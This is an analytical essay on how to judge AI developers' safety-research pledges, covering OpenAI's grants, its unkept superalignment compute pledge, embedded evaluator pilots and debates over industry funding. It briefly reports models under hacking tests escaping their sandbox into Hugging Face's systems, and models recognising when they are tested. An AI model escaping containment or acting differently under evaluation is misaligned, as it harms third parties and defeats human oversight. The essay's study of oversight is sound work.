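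The choice of measure can also make a threatening subject harmless to the company. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that many benchmarks meant to show whether a model is harmless mostly track its general capability. A company could pay independent researchers to run such tests, not interfere, and see its scores improve with each new model whether or not the models had become safer.

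A company can also fund outsiders generously while hiding what its own staff find. Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children using its virtual reality headsets. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the employees reported that Meta deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Whoever is right, the freedom of outside grantees would not have revealed this evidence.

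### False fails

A sincere company may keep research in-house because that is where the expertise, the secrets and the models are. For example, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

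Apollo also gives more general reasons. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Models can also recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo had an interest in this argument, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator and began a pilot at OpenAI seven weeks later. However, the argument does not depend on who does the evaluation.

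Goodfire, another team in that pilot, would do badly on the six questions but could still be useful. OpenAI plans to have it help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the findings, which they will use to make improvements. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. It probably is, but unlike most university papers, the findings will go straight to people who can change a training run.

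The test also doesn't measure what a company spends on safety beyond outside research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and said it would not bill customers for it. This monitoring may well cost more than all of OpenAI's grants to outsiders.

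A company that wanted to delay would also say "We had to keep it inside." One way to check the claim is to ask which secret each retained power protects, or which danger it guards against, and whether a narrower power would do. Another is to let the researchers describe their restrictions in public. OpenAI agreed to this with Apollo, which calls it "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Agreeing to this carries little risk for a company unless its restrictions are unreasonable.

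### Size against the company's means

A grant is weak evidence of motive if the company would hardly notice the expense. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its $7.5 million grant is 0.075% of that, or about an hour and forty minutes of revenue.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI announced the grant in February, when it was earning less. But even against its revenue a year before that quarter, which was a little over a third as high, the grant would be only about 0.2%. The grant is also one of several that OpenAI has made to outsiders, although the others with published amounts are similar in size or smaller.

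A better objection is that revenue does not measure what a company can afford. OpenAI is still far from profitable, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). However, it is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so investors would presumably cover a much larger grant easily.

The pledge can also be judged against the company's own account of the danger. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that AI far more capable than people could lead to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control it. A company that believes this has reason to spend a great deal on outside research, unless it thinks its own laboratory will use the money better. OpenAI says it invests heavily in its own safety research. The size of the grant therefore suggests how much OpenAI values outside research, but is weaker evidence of how seriously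 it takes the danger.

A small grant can still matter to the people who receive it, and OpenAI's grant covers about a fifth of the Alignment Project. A regulator who mainly wants the research done should compare the grant with what the field needs rather than with the company's revenue.

### The superalignment computing pledge

OpenAI made its best-known research pledge in the same 2023 announcement. It created its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The research was internal, so the pledge would have failed an independence test even if OpenAI had kept it in full. A more useful test is whether the team received the promised compute.

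Less than a year later, OpenAI dissolved the team. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got its share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later put the team's share at about 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

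Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some of them may have had grievances. But they agreed with each other and with Leike, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

In a letter from Senator Brian Schatz's office, five senators asked OpenAI about its safety practices, including what percentage of its computing went to safety research if it was not going to provide the promised 20%. OpenAI replied that summer that it would uphold the promise. In a post reproduced by NDTV, chief executive Sam Altman described the promise as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company".

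The original text partly supports Altman. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute, so the computing was never reserved for one group. But OpenAI promised the 20% for "superintelligence alignment", and described the team's work as additional to existing efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. Counting those efforts towards the 20% would make the pledge much easier to keep.

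The pledge was also too vague to check. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023:

| Reading of the pledge | First year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 units | 80 units |
| 5% each year | 5 units | 20 units |
| 1 or 2% for three years, then the rest | 1 or 2 units | 20 units |

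The team would have had good reason to complain under either of the first two readings. Under the last, the share that *The New Yorker* reported would have been on schedule. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim that it has time to keep the promise. Because the promise covers only computing secured by July 2023, it becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company adds more. If OpenAI now has ten times as much, the promised 20% is 2% of its current total.

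The pledge may still have been sincere when OpenAI made it. Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the announcement, appear to have meant it, but other executives controlled the computing power. Most of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power got worse after Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the beginning. A company can make a promise in good faith and then let the people who believed in it lose the argument over the budget. This possibility, which the two-type model leaves out, is a reason to repeat the test every year or so.

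Breaking a promise can cancel the credit a company earned by passing the independence test. Suppose 80% of good-faith firms and 40% of delaying firms keep a clear promise by its deadline. Keeping the promise then doubles the odds that a firm is acting in good faith, and breaking it cuts them to a third (20/60). If passing the independence test had raised a company's odds from even to 3 to 1, breaking the promise would return them to even. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if, among firms with the same motive, passing one check does not make passing the other more likely. If one capable manager is behind both results, the second should change the odds by less than this calculation gives.

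### Access for embedded evaluators

OpenAI acted sooner on a more recent promise. In September 2026, Altman said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, and in November the company announced a pilot with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

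OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Its announcement of the pilot is titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had run the pilot at all, since nobody had forced it to, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment.

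That seems right for now. Access to training data, source code and unreleased models is much more than outsiders usually get, but no employee works under these conditions. Two months is also a short time to build a secure programme of this kind. If OpenAI published a date for the second phase and a list of what it will add, outsiders could check whether it follows through.

### Findings tied to decisions

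A company can pay every dollar it pledged and still ignore the results. To rule this out, it can say in advance which findings would lead to which decisions. Without such a commitment, it can respond to any bad result by calling for more research.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* proposed milestones such as a taxonomy of AI risks. Casper and colleagues object that nobody could tell when such a milestone had been reached, and that a database of AI risks published earlier had arguably met the taxonomy milestone already.

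OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, comes closer. It defines a "critical" level of hacking ability. Constantin reports that after tests on 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached this level. The test results and the Hugging Face breach led the company to pause reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

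This is good evidence that an unwelcome result can change what OpenAI does. It is weaker evidence about outside research, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided which safeguards were enough. OpenAI can also rewrite the threshold. A research pledge could let an independent evaluator decide whether a model has crossed a threshold the company published beforehand.

The pledge also has to require action early enough. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and that engineers discounted warnings partly because of this record. A company that promised to act only after somebody had documented serious harm could keep its promise and still act too late.

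### Three views on taking the money

Researchers face a related choice, since they have to decide whether to accept a company's money before anyone can be sure of its motives.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the industry behind it, takes no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it examines. Foundations fund it, generally without earmarking the money for particular projects. AI Now presents refusing corporate money as a rule for itself, but the best argument for the rule applies more widely. Holman and Bruner showed that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it, so safeguards on individual studies don't protect the field as a whole. When researchers refuse the money, companies can't use it to choose whose work grows. Outsiders can also check a refusal much more easily than the terms of a contract.

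Refusing industry money is much harder for some researchers than for others. A policy institute can do much of its work from public documents and interviews, while a group that trains models needs expensive computing. By 2011, industry was paying for two-thirds of medical research worldwide, according to Social Science Space's *The Perils of Industry Funded Research* (2019). A field that turned down that much money would do far less research, including research on harm. Foundations also have donors and preferences of their own.

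*The promise and perils of industry‐funded science* (Holman and Elliott, 2018) treats industry funding as a source of both benefits and dangers, which points towards accepting it under strict rules. The argument for doing so is that the worst abuses come through particular powers that funders hold, and a contract can remove them. Social Science Space describes a junior academic who discovered that her supervisor's contract with an industry funder restricted what she could publish. A university that refused such terms would have protected her and kept the money. The Health Effects Institute has made strict rules work for decades, though few AI funds have its balance of opposed sponsors.

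The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that defends industry-funded research, takes a third view: everyone has biases, so research should be judged only by its quality, not by who paid for it. RealClearHealth's *Does Industry Funding Corrupt Science?* (2026) objects to the "shill gambit", in which people dismiss a scientist as bought instead of answering the evidence. The complaint is fair, since company funding does not make a result false. Judging research by its quality is also more practical in AI than in medicine. Repeating a drug trial takes years and needs patients, but anyone with enough computing can rerun an experiment on an open model if the researchers publish their code and data.

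Careful methods and open data do not reveal which questions a sponsor declined to fund. The usual quality checklists did not detect the funding effect in drug trials either.

### Evidence that would divide them

Researchers could test part of the disagreement cheaply. A fund with many more good applications than it can pay for could ask a developer's staff and an independent panel to separately rank the same proposals. If the two groups chose much the same topics and methods, letting industry select research would be less dangerous than AI Now's supporters fear. If the developer's staff consistently ranked studies of the developer's current products lower than the panel did, strict rules would at least have to stop the company from choosing which proposals to fund.

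A harder experiment would show whether the money itself changes results. The fund could draw lots to decide which approved projects received company money and which received public money, with the same contract for both. Assessors who didn't know the source of the money would then judge the conclusions. If the company-funded projects were more favourable to developers, even strict rules would not be enough, and the case for refusing company money would be much stronger. If there was no difference, the rules would be working. A fund that supports 60 projects at a time would need about seven rounds to detect an effect as large as the one in the Cochrane review.

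The third view can also be tested. One group of expert readers would get the methods, code and data of a set of safety studies, and a second group would get the same material plus the name of the funder. Both groups would then predict which results independent researchers could replicate. If the second group did no better, readers could safely ignore who paid for a finished study, but they would still need to know who paid when asking why nobody had done some other study.
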